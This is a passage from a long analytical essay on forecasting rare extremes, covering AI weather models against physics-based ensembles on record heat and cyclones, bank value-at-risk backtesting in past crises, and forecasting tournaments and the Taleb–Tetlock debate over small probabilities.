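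They also summarize a follow-up study of 2022, with Zhang as a co-author, in which HRES and three AI models started from the same data and were scored against the same data. HRES was ahead when judged only on observed records. With the conversion and the tail-focused score, it was still best at short ranges but no longer consistently ahead at longer ones. The AI models lost most of their points by missing records, while HRES lost most of its points through false alarms. This suggests that some of HRES's short-range advantage is real, though smaller than the 2020 comparison implied.

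### Differences in the tail that scores miss

The first two forecasts in the table above differ by only 0.05 in expected score, although one gives a 10% chance of 45°C and the other gives none. The difference is much smaller for rarer events. Suppose a model cannot predict temperatures above a limit that the weather exceeds in one case out of 10,000, and the true probability falls by a factor of 2.7 with each degree above that limit. The limit then makes the model's average CRPS worse by 0.000000005 degrees, which is too small to detect in any record of real forecasts.

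Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that every proper scoring rule has this limitation, including those that focus on the tail. Let G be the true distribution and H another distribution with a much fatter tail. A forecaster who mixes a small share λ of H into G has an expected score that is worse by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

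where S(G, H) is the expected score of forecast G when outcomes follow H. The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty shrinks to nothing as λ does. Far enough out, however, the mixture always has the fat tail of H, however small λ is. The forecaster can overstate the most distant extremes by any factor at almost no cost.

Asking directly for a number that describes the tail, such as its exponent, doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no score makes the true exponent the best answer in every case. A mixture of two power laws has the exponent of the one with the fatter tail, however small its share. But the expected score of any answer changes gradually with that share, so at some point the right exponent and a wrong one get the same expected score.

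Good scores at the level of the old record are thus evidence of how a model handles weather near that level, where there are thousands of cases, but not of whether it has a ceiling far beyond it. *Beyond the record* compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one in 2022, raising the threshold in steps up to two standard deviations of the yearly extremes beyond the record. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage in the threshold-weighted CRPS grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at the highest threshold.

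WeatherNext2's advantage at the highest threshold is weak evidence against a ceiling, because only 28 heat cases were left there and some of them probably belonged to the same heat wave. Most of the advantage also came from days without extreme heat. The physics-based ensemble had given these extremes about eight times as much probability as their frequency justified. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Even at the level of the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext2's improvement came from days without a record. The improvement therefore mostly reflects skill at avoiding false alarms, and it doesn't show that WeatherNext2 misses fewer heat waves.

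The results for extreme cold were more encouraging. Across the 203 cases at the highest threshold, WeatherNext2's tail score was 0.38 degrees, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74. The improvement came from forecasting the extremes better, not from fewer false alarms.

### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers treat a computer reconstruction as the truth. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, which has a grid spacing of about 31 km, and HRES against its own starting data, which has a spacing of about 9 km. This common practice is meant to avoid penalizing a model for differences between the two datasets. But the datasets often contain different extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, and only 317,268 appeared in both.

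The 2020 test was probably easier for HRES. Zhang and colleagues chose the records from ERA5, and some of those cases are extreme partly because of errors in ERA5. They report that the HRES data were slightly less extreme in the same cases, so HRES had less extreme values to predict.

*Beyond the record* repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, changing only the dataset used as truth. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when judged against ERA5, but larger errors when judged against the HRES data. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so the wind result is the most robust evidence for physics-based models.

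The findings in favour of AI ensembles also depend on which dataset is used as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used HRES data, and WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen had extra training on such data. When the researchers switched to ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead, when it is night over most of the world's land. The AI ensembles scored better half a day later.

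Weather stations offer a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext2's Brier skill for heat records was 10% three days ahead and 19% half a day later. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16%. The AI ensembles still missed many records. At the stations, 50–52% of records were above every AI run, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A grid-cell forecast smooths out local peaks, so the much lower share of 9–17% for grid cells is too optimistic for a particular town.

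### How new the records were

A "record" in these studies is a value beyond the range of 1979–2017, but some of the models were also trained on later years. The GraphCast version used for the 2020 forecasts was trained on data through 2019, and the WeatherNext2 version used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, so some of the supposed records were not beyond the range of those models' training data.

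In a stable climate, a given year has a 1 in 40 chance of beating the previous 39 and a 1 in 44 chance of beating the previous 43, so about one in eleven of the 2022 records would have been within the range of WeatherNext2's training data. In a warming climate the share is probably larger, because the four additional years were warmer than most of the earlier ones.

*Beyond the record* avoids this problem by counting only values beyond the range of 1979–2021. Scored against ERA5, WeatherNext2 still did better than the physics-based ensemble on heat, cold and wind records at every range from two to ten days. Two AI ensembles whose training data ended in 2019 did too. A smaller version of GenCast, with training data through 2018, did better on heat and cold but 29% worse on wind two days ahead. All the advantages shrank at longer ranges, and for heat they were between 2% and 10% at ten days.

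Zhang and colleagues tested the operational version of GraphCast, which had extra training on data for 2016–2021. That period includes the test year, 2020, but the model still had larger errors than HRES on that year's records. Because those events were in the training data, a lack of similar examples can't be the whole reason for the errors. This supports the explanation that forecasting the mean causes at least part of the gap with HRES.

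A local record can also be an ordinary value elsewhere. A July temperature of 40°C broke the record in London in 2022 but is common in Baghdad. Since the researchers defined records by month, a record for January might be a normal temperature for the same place in April. Zhang and colleagues count any value beyond the local range as out of distribution. But to forecast a local heat record, a model may only need to apply what it learned from other places, as FourCastNet did when strong storms in one ocean were missing from its training data.

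Conversely, a weather pattern unlike anything in the training data can occur without breaking any temperature record. None of these comparisons tests such patterns separately, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a weakness in extrapolation. The results do show that any such weakness didn't make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting the heat records of 2022.

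### Storm tracks and storm winds

Rarity alone is also a poor predictor of which cyclone tracks an AI model gets wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, compared Pangu-Weather with HRES on 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather's average position error was 13.5% smaller than that of HRES for the 83 typhoons on ordinary tracks and 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. For the seven that looped, the rarest type, it was 32.9% smaller. Xu and colleagues suggest that a sudden turn depends on the fine structure of the storm's core, which AI models represent badly. The evidence is suggestive at best, because only 14 storms turned suddenly and the researchers defined that category by what the storms went on to do.

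The October 2026 study *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compares ensembles more broadly, using 125 cyclones from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. The researchers turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and scored it by the probability density at the storm's actual position. FGN (WeatherNext2) scored higher than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data, and the operational GenCast did so on 78%. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 scored higher than the physics-based ensemble on 68% of 106 storms from 2021–2023.

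FGN was also better at placing the area of strongest wind, but not at forecasting its strength. FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds for roughly the first week or more, while the physics-based ensemble's average stayed within 10% of the HRES data. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors, but in their storms lower pressure went with stronger wind almost as closely as in the HRES data (a rank correlation of about −0.83, compared with −0.88).

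The researchers included only cyclones that reached hurricane strength at some point, 178 in all. The comparison therefore can't show whether any of the ensembles forecasts hurricanes that never form.

The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5, the main training set, understates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model could reproduce the storms in ERA5 perfectly and still forecast winds that are too weak. The winds and pressures in the AI forecasts stayed close to those in ERA5 even after extra training on the more detailed HRES data.

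## The record of bank risk models in market crises

Banks have made daily forecasts of rare losses since the early 1990s, and regulators count how often the actual losses are larger than forecast. The usual forecast is the 99% value at risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days.

Most banks estimate value at risk (VaR) by historical simulation. A bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of a recent period. With 500 days of history, the 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss. *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025) cites a 2010 study in which 73% of the institutions that disclosed their method used historical simulation. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined five large US banks, which used one to five years of history and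 updated the market data with an average lag of about a month.

A GARCH model reacts faster. It forecasts tomorrow's variance from today's:

σ²(tomorrow) = b₀ + b₁σ²(today) + b₂ε²(today)

Here σ² is the forecast variance, ε is the part of today's return that the model did not predict, and the b's are constants fitted to past returns. A large move in either direction raises the forecast variance at once, and the effect then fades. If returns follow a bell curve with a mean near zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times σ.

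### How regulators check the estimates

A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception. A correct model should have 2.5 of them in 250 trading days, about a year. The probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding this up for ten or more exceptions gives 0.025%, or about one in 4,000. The formula assumes that exceptions are independent. For a correct model they are, because the chance is 1% each day whatever happened the day before. A cluster of exceptions is therefore evidence against a model too.

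The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international banking standards, sorts the results into three zones. Its probabilities show how much a year of data can reveal:

| True share of days with an exception | Green zone (0–4) | Amber zone (5–9) | Red zone (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
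| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

If a bank's losses exceed its value at risk (VaR) twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of a green result. US regulators multiply the VaR by 3 to set the capital a bank must hold. The multiplier rises in steps once a bank has five exceptions (days when losses exceed the VaR), and reaches 4 at ten exceptions.

### The crisis of 2007–09

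Before June 2007, the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied were too cautious. Their average VaR was about twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days, and their losses almost never exceeded VaR. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7–4% of days at three of the banks, on 5% at the fourth, and on 10%, or 25 trading days a year, at the fifth.

From the early 2000s through the crisis, all but one of the banks had an overall exception rate statistically compatible with 1%. The average looked right because the risk estimates were too high before the crisis and much too low during it.

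The banks' average VaR rose slowly until late 2008, more than a year after losses had become much more volatile. GARCH models fitted to the banks' own trading results also had too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks' VaRs did, and they were not clustered. These models sometimes overreacted to a single bad day. According to the peer-reviewed version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), the banks' VaRs were too high again after the crisis.

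### Twenty-five standard deviations

A hedge fund run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs lost 27% of its value between January and August 2007. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that if losses followed a bell curve, one that large should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years.

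No amount of prior confidence in the bell curve could survive that. Suppose a manager gave only a one-in-a-million chance to some alternative model, under which such a loss happens once in a million days. After a single 25-standard-deviation day, the odds in favor of the alternative would be

(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶) / (3 × 10⁻¹³⁸) ≈ 3 × 10¹²⁵ to 1

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998 after what two of its partners called a "10 sigma" event. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that this figure is better evidence that the fund's risk model was wrong than that the event was so rare. Taleb compares it to measuring a table with an unreliable ruler, where we learn more about the ruler than about the table.

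Assuming fatter tails corrects only part of the error. With a tail as fat as the stock market's, which has an exponent of 3 (a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom), a loss of 25 standard deviations occurs about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues are therefore wrong, for a tail this fat, to say in a footnote that fatter tails would make no practical difference because the odds would still be hopeless. But three such losses on consecutive, independent days would still have a probability of about one in 400 trillion, so the estimated standard deviation must also have been wrong. If the true figure had risen to ten times the estimate, Viniar's moves would have been an unremarkable 2.5 standard deviations. The economist John Kay thinks Viniar meant that the moves were far larger than anything the bank's risk managers had experienced.

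Kay reports that when Switzerland stopped limiting the value of the franc in January 2015, Viniar's successor described a "20-plus standard deviation" event. Earlier prices had been calm because of the central bank's policy, so they contained almost no information about what would happen when the policy ended.

### March 2020

The nine most important US banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, according to Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, a note by Federal Reserve staff. That is 6.3 per bank, when a correct model should have had about 0.6 in the quarter's 62 trading days. To find out whether the banks' models were to blame, the researchers ran simpler ones on market indexes and counted exceptions:

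| Model | US stocks | Treasury bonds | Corporate bonds | Equal mix of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| GARCH, updated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, week-old data and 2019 settings | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

The banks did about as well as the best of these, although their portfolios were much more complicated. Abboud and colleagues conclude that the exceptions came more from unusual markets than from deficient models.

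This shows that the banks did no worse than their peers, but not that their models were right. Even the best benchmark had six exceptions on the mixed portfolio, and a correct model has about a one-in-26,000 chance of six or more in a quarter. All the models underestimated the risk. *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) also reports that exceptions on individual trading desks in the previous ten business days helped predict new ones, which would not happen if the models were correct.

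The exceptions also overstated the harm to the banks. Regulators calculate them as if a bank had kept the previous day's positions unchanged, but the largest banks more than made up the resulting losses with new trades during the day.

Later shocks have been milder. US banks had 34 exceptions in the second quarter of 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* compares this with 207 in the first quarter of 2020. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the bank's capital multiplier rose to 3.5, the level for six exceptions in 250 days. A correct model has a 4% chance of producing six or more exceptions in that period, so the count alone is weak evidence that JP Morgan's model is wrong. Buttle (2026), in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*, reports that US exceptions more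 than doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why the estimates were too low

The banks' VaRs rose slowly because of how historical simulation calculates them. Suppose volatility triples overnight and stays there, and returns follow a bell curve. Losses then exceed the old VaR on 22% of days. With 500 days of history, the VaR is the fifth-largest loss. After 100 turbulent days, nearly all of the five largest losses come from those days, so losses exceed the VaR on about 5% of days. The rate falls to 2% after 250 days and reaches 1% only after 500. Such a bank would have about 16 exceptions in the first year of the crisis. A longer history or a lag in the data slows the adjustment further.

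Assuming thin tails causes a small error at the 99% level and a larger one further out. If the true tail exponent is 3 and a bank has the right standard deviation but assumes a bell curve, losses exceed its VaR on 1.4% of days instead of 1%, or about one extra exception a year. The loss exceeded on one day in 1,000 is 5.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 under the bell curve. Historical simulation, which makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, also failed in both crises.

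A model can account for both changing volatility and extreme losses by combining a volatility forecast with the generalized Pareto tail of extreme value theory. *Is there a “good” Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) found that such a model was more reliable in 2008 than standard ones and would have protected banks' trading portfolios. But when O’Brien and Szerszen applied a similar model to five banks' own trading results, it underestimated the average size of losses that exceeded value at risk during the crisis.

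Losses that normally offset each other can also arrive together. If ten positions have the same standard deviation and every pair has correlation ρ, the risk of the portfolio, as a share of the risk if all ten moved in step, is

√((1 + 9ρ)/10)

When correlations rise, a portfolio can become riskier even though no single position has become more volatile. Suppose a portfolio holds ten equal positions with the same volatility, and every pair has correlation ρ. Its volatility is 53% of what it would be if all the positions moved together when ρ is 0.2, and 91% when ρ is 0.8, an increase of 71%. The 2020 data fit the explanation that rising correlations contributed to exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the model's value-at-risk estimate. At the nine banks, the average exception came with losses in more than two of four broad lines of business. In five of the six benchmark models that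 Federal Reserve staff tried, the mix of stocks and bonds had more exceptions than any of its parts.

Data from firms that failed are often missing. Suppose 100 hedge funds each have a 5% chance of a fatal loss this year, and five of them collapse. An analyst who studies only the 95 survivors finds no fatal losses, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3%, below the true rate of 5%. One large hedge fund database keeps funds that have dropped out in a separate "graveyard", which *WARNING* (2010) plots alongside the live funds. The five banks in the study of 2007–09 had data running through all the major events of the crisis, so the study could not have included a bank that collapsed in 2008. The full record of bank risk models in that crisis is therefore probably worse than the record of those five banks.

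### Forecasts that change the market

Banks' risk estimates can move market prices. Suppose a trading desk has a VaR limit of $10 million and holds an asset whose daily standard deviation is 1%. If returns follow a bell curve, the desk can hold up to $429 million of the asset. If the standard deviation doubles, a desk at its limit must sell half its holding. When many banks have similar models and limits, they sell at the same time, which lowers the price and raises measured volatility, forcing them to sell more. In calm markets, the same rules encourage them all to buy. O'Brien and Berkowitz describe this argument in *Estimating Bank Trading Risk*.

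The evidence from 2007–09 for such a spiral is weak. The VaRs of different banks did rise together, but so slowly that O'Brien and Szerszen doubt the increases could have caused strong feedback. This suggests a trade-off, since models that react faster would have fewer exceptions but could force more banks to sell at once.

Banks must hold more capital when their models produce too many exceptions, which are days when trading losses exceed the model's estimate. Without intervention, the exceptions of March 2020 would have raised US banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion, or 9% of the total for market risk, just as regulators wanted them to keep lending. Regulators first froze the multipliers that link exceptions to capital requirements, and later disregarded every exception from March 6 to March 27. This was reasonable in an emergency, but it also means that banks are least likely to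 be penalized for a bad model during the periods when it fails most.

In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his testimony to the US Congress, Taleb argues that measuring risk leads people to take more of it, even when they know the measurement is unreliable. He cites research by Mary Kate Stimmler in which people took more risk when a result came from a complicated formula than when the same result came from a simple one. He wants simple rules that don't use probabilities, and he wants bankers to bear the consequences of their own mistakes. The experiment supports his preference for simplicity, but it doesn't show that banks with no risk estimate would take less risk.

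### Expected shortfall at 97.5%

After the 2007–09 crisis, regulators first added a "stressed" VaR, based on the worst period in the data. A later international reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, replaces VaR in the capital formula with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Under a bell curve, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. With a tail exponent of 3, expected shortfall is 2.91 and VaR is 2.62. The change therefore raises capital requirements mainly for portfolios with fat tails.

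Expected shortfall also corrects a perverse feature of VaR, which can be larger for a portfolio than for its parts added together. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million. The 99% VaR of either loan alone is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1.8%, so the VaR of the pair is $100 million. The 97.5% expected shortfall is $36 million for each loan and $72 million for the pair, and it can never exceed the sum of the parts for any portfolio.

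Under the new rules, banks calculate expected shortfall only for stressed market conditions, so their capital requirements should no longer jump whenever markets become volatile. This improvement comes from using stressed-market data, not from expected shortfall itself. Adoption has been slow, and *Tariff turbulence piles pressure on banks' VAR models*, from April 2025, describes banks still setting capital by the sum of two VaR measures.

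Critics object that expected shortfall is harder to backtest because a year contains only about six losses beyond the 97.5% level. Also, no score makes the true expected shortfall the best answer in every case, and tail exponents have the same problem.

Forecasts of expected shortfall can be tested against actual losses. Statisticians have found scores that evaluate VaR and expected shortfall together, and *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) cites direct tests that Carlo Acerbi and Balazs Szekely published in 2014. One of these tests takes each exception day, when the loss exceeds VaR, divides the loss by that day's forecast of expected shortfall, and adds up the results. If the model is correct, the total over 250 days should average 250 × 0.025 = 6.25, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A bank with six exceptions, each with a loss 1.5 times the forecast, would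 have a total of 9, which would not be unusual even for a correct model.

Expected shortfall can be tested, but a year of data will reveal only large errors. The new rules avoid this problem by continuing to count VaR exceptions, as Abboud and colleagues explain, but that count does not reflect the size of the losses.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, a bank assumes a set of market moves, such as a 30% fall in share prices and a doubling of oil prices, and calculates what its current positions would lose, without needing to estimate the probability of those moves. The moves can be larger than any in the data and can all happen at once, so a stress test can cover a gray swan such as the end of a currency peg.

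But somebody has to choose the moves. On February 6, 2020, a few weeks before the crash, the Federal Reserve published the "severely adverse" scenario for that year's tests. Abboud and colleagues compare it with what happened:

| Market | Scenario | Largest move in the first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| US share prices (S&P 500) | −26% | −34% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | −0.60 points | −1.34 points |
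| Extra yield on top-rated 5-year municipal bonds | +0.28 points | +2.15 points |
| Crude oil | −32% | −67% |
| Gold | +11% | −12.5% |
| Cost of insuring highly rated corporate debt | +433% | +247% |
| Commercial mortgage securities | −44% | −12% |

(The last column measures from the highest point to the lowest within the quarter, which makes the real moves look somewhat larger than a comparison of start and end would.)

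The scenario was too mild for government bonds, municipal bonds and oil, and too severe for corporate debt and mortgages. Gold rose in the scenario, but its actual price fell sharply at one point. A bank that had bought gold as protection would have looked safer in the test than it was in March.

A stress test also doesn't show how much protection is worth buying, so managers end up guessing how likely the scenario is. Banks can rely less on imagination by searching mechanically for a portfolio's weak points. Treasury Management International's *Market Risk Measurement in Context* describes tests that do this by applying arbitrary shocks, without using history or judgment. These tests are still limited to the kinds of shock that the bank's software can represent.

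### Machine-learned risk models

Recent studies report that machine-learned models do better than GARCH in turbulent markets, but the evidence is limited. *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (2025) tested 95% VaR forecasts for the S&P 500 on 1,257 days from 2020 to 2024. A correct model would have had about 63 exceptions. An LSTM, the type of network used in the flood models, had 68, a simpler statistical model had 75, and GARCH had 130. The LSTM's exceptions showed no significant clustering.

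GARCH's result is surprisingly bad for a period that includes several calm years, so part of the LSTM's lead may come from a weak benchmark. *Bridging Econometrics and AI* (2025) also reports better results for learned models, in a sample that includes the COVID-19 crash. One of its models learns by trial and error, with a reward based on its forecast errors and how often losses exceed the VaR.

Developers have also begun to try foundation models, which learn from a large collection of unrelated data series and then forecast a new one without further training. In principle, these models could apply what they learned from crises in other markets, as weather models did with storms from other oceans. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that financial applications remain limited.

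The S&P 500 test covers a single index, not a bank's changing portfolio, and losses at the 95% level are far smaller than those that threaten a bank. A correct 99.9% VaR would have had about one exception in the five years, too few to show which model is better on the worst days.

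## Forecasting tournaments and human judgement of small probabilities

A bank can check its risk model every trading day, but wars, coups and pandemics are too rare for such frequent checks. Governments mostly rely on people to judge how likely these events are, and forecasting tournaments are the main way to find out how accurate those judgements are.

The best-known tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had five university teams compete to predict world events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The team trained volunteers in probability and had them work in groups.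 Each year it put the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into groups of their own. They stayed accurate year after year, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had just been lucky.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that the project's average Brier scores were 25–70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. These are the winners' own figures, although IARPA oversaw the scoring. The tournaments' version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gave Syria's president a 60% chance of staying in power would score 0.32 if he stayed and 0.72 if he fell. (The worked example by Mellers and colleagues gives 0.16 and 0.36, which leaves out one of the two terms.)

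The organisers chose questions about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely, because nobody can show much skill on questions whose answers are nearly certain. The results are therefore good evidence of skill in that range. Forecasters can make fairly fine distinctions within it, since accuracy fell significantly when researchers rounded the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10%.

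One of the winning methods could make forecasts worse outside that range. The project combined its volunteers' forecasts into average odds, then raised those odds to a power, which usually pushes the result towards 0 or 1. With a power of 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84%, which may be right if each volunteer knows something the others don't. But a forecast of 1% becomes 0.01%, and a tournament without rare events can't show whether that is an improvement.

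### How many questions a test of rare events needs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many unrelated events a 1% chance, and an evaluator suspects that the true rate is 3%. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a good forecaster and wants an 80% chance of catching a bad one. If p₀ is the stated rate and p₁ the suspected one, the number of questions needed is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

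| Stated probability | Suspected true rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 20 |
| 1% | 3% | about 240 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | about 24,000 |

(The formula uses a bell-curve approximation. An exact calculation for the second row gives slightly more.)

In each of the last two rows, the evaluator expects 2.4 events if the forecaster is right and 7.2 if the suspicion is right. Rarer events require more questions to reach the same expected counts. The intelligence tournaments had about 125 questions a year, so 24,000 questions would take about 190 years.

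Daily updates don't solve this. A forecast may well drop to 1% as a deadline approaches, but a hundred daily forecasts on one question still have only one outcome.

### The argument over COVID-19

Taleb first criticised these tournaments in passing, during a dispute about COVID-19. In March 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions about the pandemic without reliable data. Taleb (2020) replied in a short statement that June, and *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) set out the full argument.

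Ioannidis and Taleb both thought the early forecasts of the pandemic had been bad. According to his critics, Ioannidis wanted more evidence before governments acted. Taleb and his co-authors thought poor data was itself a reason to act early, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before take-off.

Their statistical argument rests on an analysis of 72 past pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. They estimated a tail exponent below 1, which implies that the average death toll never converges as more pandemics are added to the sample. The true average is finite, because a pandemic cannot kill more people than exist, but it would still be nearly useless as a forecast. For example, if the exponent were 0.5, with a minimum of 1,000 deaths and a maximum of 8 billion, half of all pandemics would kill fewer than about 4,000 people, but the average would be 2.8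 million, and only about 2% of pandemics would exceed it.

This is a strong argument against giving a single number for the next pandemic's death toll, but a much weaker one against forecasting next week's hospital admissions, because the forecaster knows the current number of infections and doesn't have to treat the outcome as a random draw from the history of all pandemics. Taleb and colleagues also show why longer forecasts of an epidemic go wrong. If infections grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day, they multiply by about 400 in 60 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, the average multiple is about 730. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected number of cases, even when the errors in the rate average to zero.

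Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that the 72 pandemics were a biased selection, since tens of millions of outbreaks with a couple of deaths must have occurred in history. Those small outbreaks affect the chance that a newly discovered outbreak will reach 1,000 deaths, which is tiny if there have been millions of them. They don't affect the exponent, because it describes only outbreaks that have passed 1,000 deaths. COVID-19 was already past that threshold, with more than 7,000 deaths, by the time Ioannidis published his warning.

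They also calculated that, in most of the hardest-hit places, the daily risk to a person under 65 was similar to that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues answer that car accidents aren't contagious. When one infection leads to others, a low risk to each person is a poor guide to the risk to society. The calculation also used deaths that occurred while people were taking precautions.

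The case for acting early is strongest for cheap measures. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks for better data lets them grow 25-fold, so quarantining travellers at once is a good bet even if the alarm may be false. Ioannidis's demand for evidence is more convincing for costly measures that last for months. Taleb and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe lockdowns as a consequence of not having acted earlier and warn of lasting damage.

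### Tetlock's reply and Taleb's answer

In a footnote, Taleb and colleagues wrote that using "sports-like" tournaments to assess tail risks "is simply wrong and violates elementary probability theory". Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never aimed to assess tail risks with tournaments. They had set out to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and they thought this could complement Taleb's work on extreme risks.

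They illustrate the point with hypothetical curves, loosely based on tournament data, for how many false alarms a forecaster must accept to catch a given share of real events:

| Real events caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The table supports Taleb's argument more than its makers intended. For someone who must not miss a catastrophe, the relevant row is the bottom one, where superforecasters have little advantage. Rarity also increases the share of alarms that are false. If one case in 1,000 is a real event, a superforecaster who catches half of the events raises 50 correct alarms and about 16,000 false ones in 100,000 cases.

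Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that precautions, like the height of a levee, depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Taleb and colleagues admit that some claims of risk are frivolous, and they limit their demand for precaution to threats that can multiply and affect a whole system. But people have described genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as such threats, and somebody has to decide which of these claims to ignore. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it pays for itself on average when the chance of the loss is above one in 1,000. Calling the loss infinite doesn't remove the need to estimate that chance, because every precaution against such threats then looks worthwhile, and a government can't pay for them all.

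This argument seems right, but it shows only that people need small probabilities, not that tournaments can supply good ones. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and that nobody knows how quickly.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with the distinction behind Taleb's four quadrants, between the probability of a disaster and the expected loss from it. If P(x) is the probability that the outcome exceeds x, the expected loss from outcomes above a threshold K is

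K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, from x = K upwards

The first term is the forecaster's probability multiplied by the size of the threshold. The second accounts for how far outcomes exceed the threshold. If the tail is fat enough, the second term is larger than the first, and it is infinite when the tail exponent is 1 or less.

The probability of an event and its expected harm can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the chance of a war that kills more than 1,000 people falls from 10% to 5%, while the average death toll of such wars rises from 10,000 to 100,000. A forecaster who correctly reports the lower probability gets an excellent Brier score, even though expected deaths have risen from 1,000 to 5,000.

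Taleb and colleagues go too far when they conclude that skill at estimating the probability "provides no information" about the expected loss. If the shape of the tail stays the same, the probability multiplies both terms of their formula, so a threefold error in the probability produces a threefold error in the expected loss. A planner needs both good probabilities and the shape of the tail, but yes-or-no questions with a single threshold can't provide the shape.

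They also prove a new result about the reverse conversion, from a probability to a size. For a power law with exponent α, the level that outcomes exceed with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α). Halving P raises that level by 26% if α is 3, but quadruples it if α is 0.5. A small error in the probability can therefore become a very large error in the height of a sea wall, and the average error can be infinite if the true probability might be arbitrarily close to zero. This risk is greatest when few past events support the estimate. It affects anyone who designs for a stated probability, but not tournament forecasters, who are given the threshold and estimate only the probability.

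A tournament could partly avoid the problem by asking about many thresholds. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes letting forecasters choose the thresholds themselves, for example by naming the number of deaths they think has a 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded. That would produce a distribution instead of a single probability. It would still not cover the most distant part of the tail, where no proper score can detect an error anyway.

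### Ways of judging a small probability

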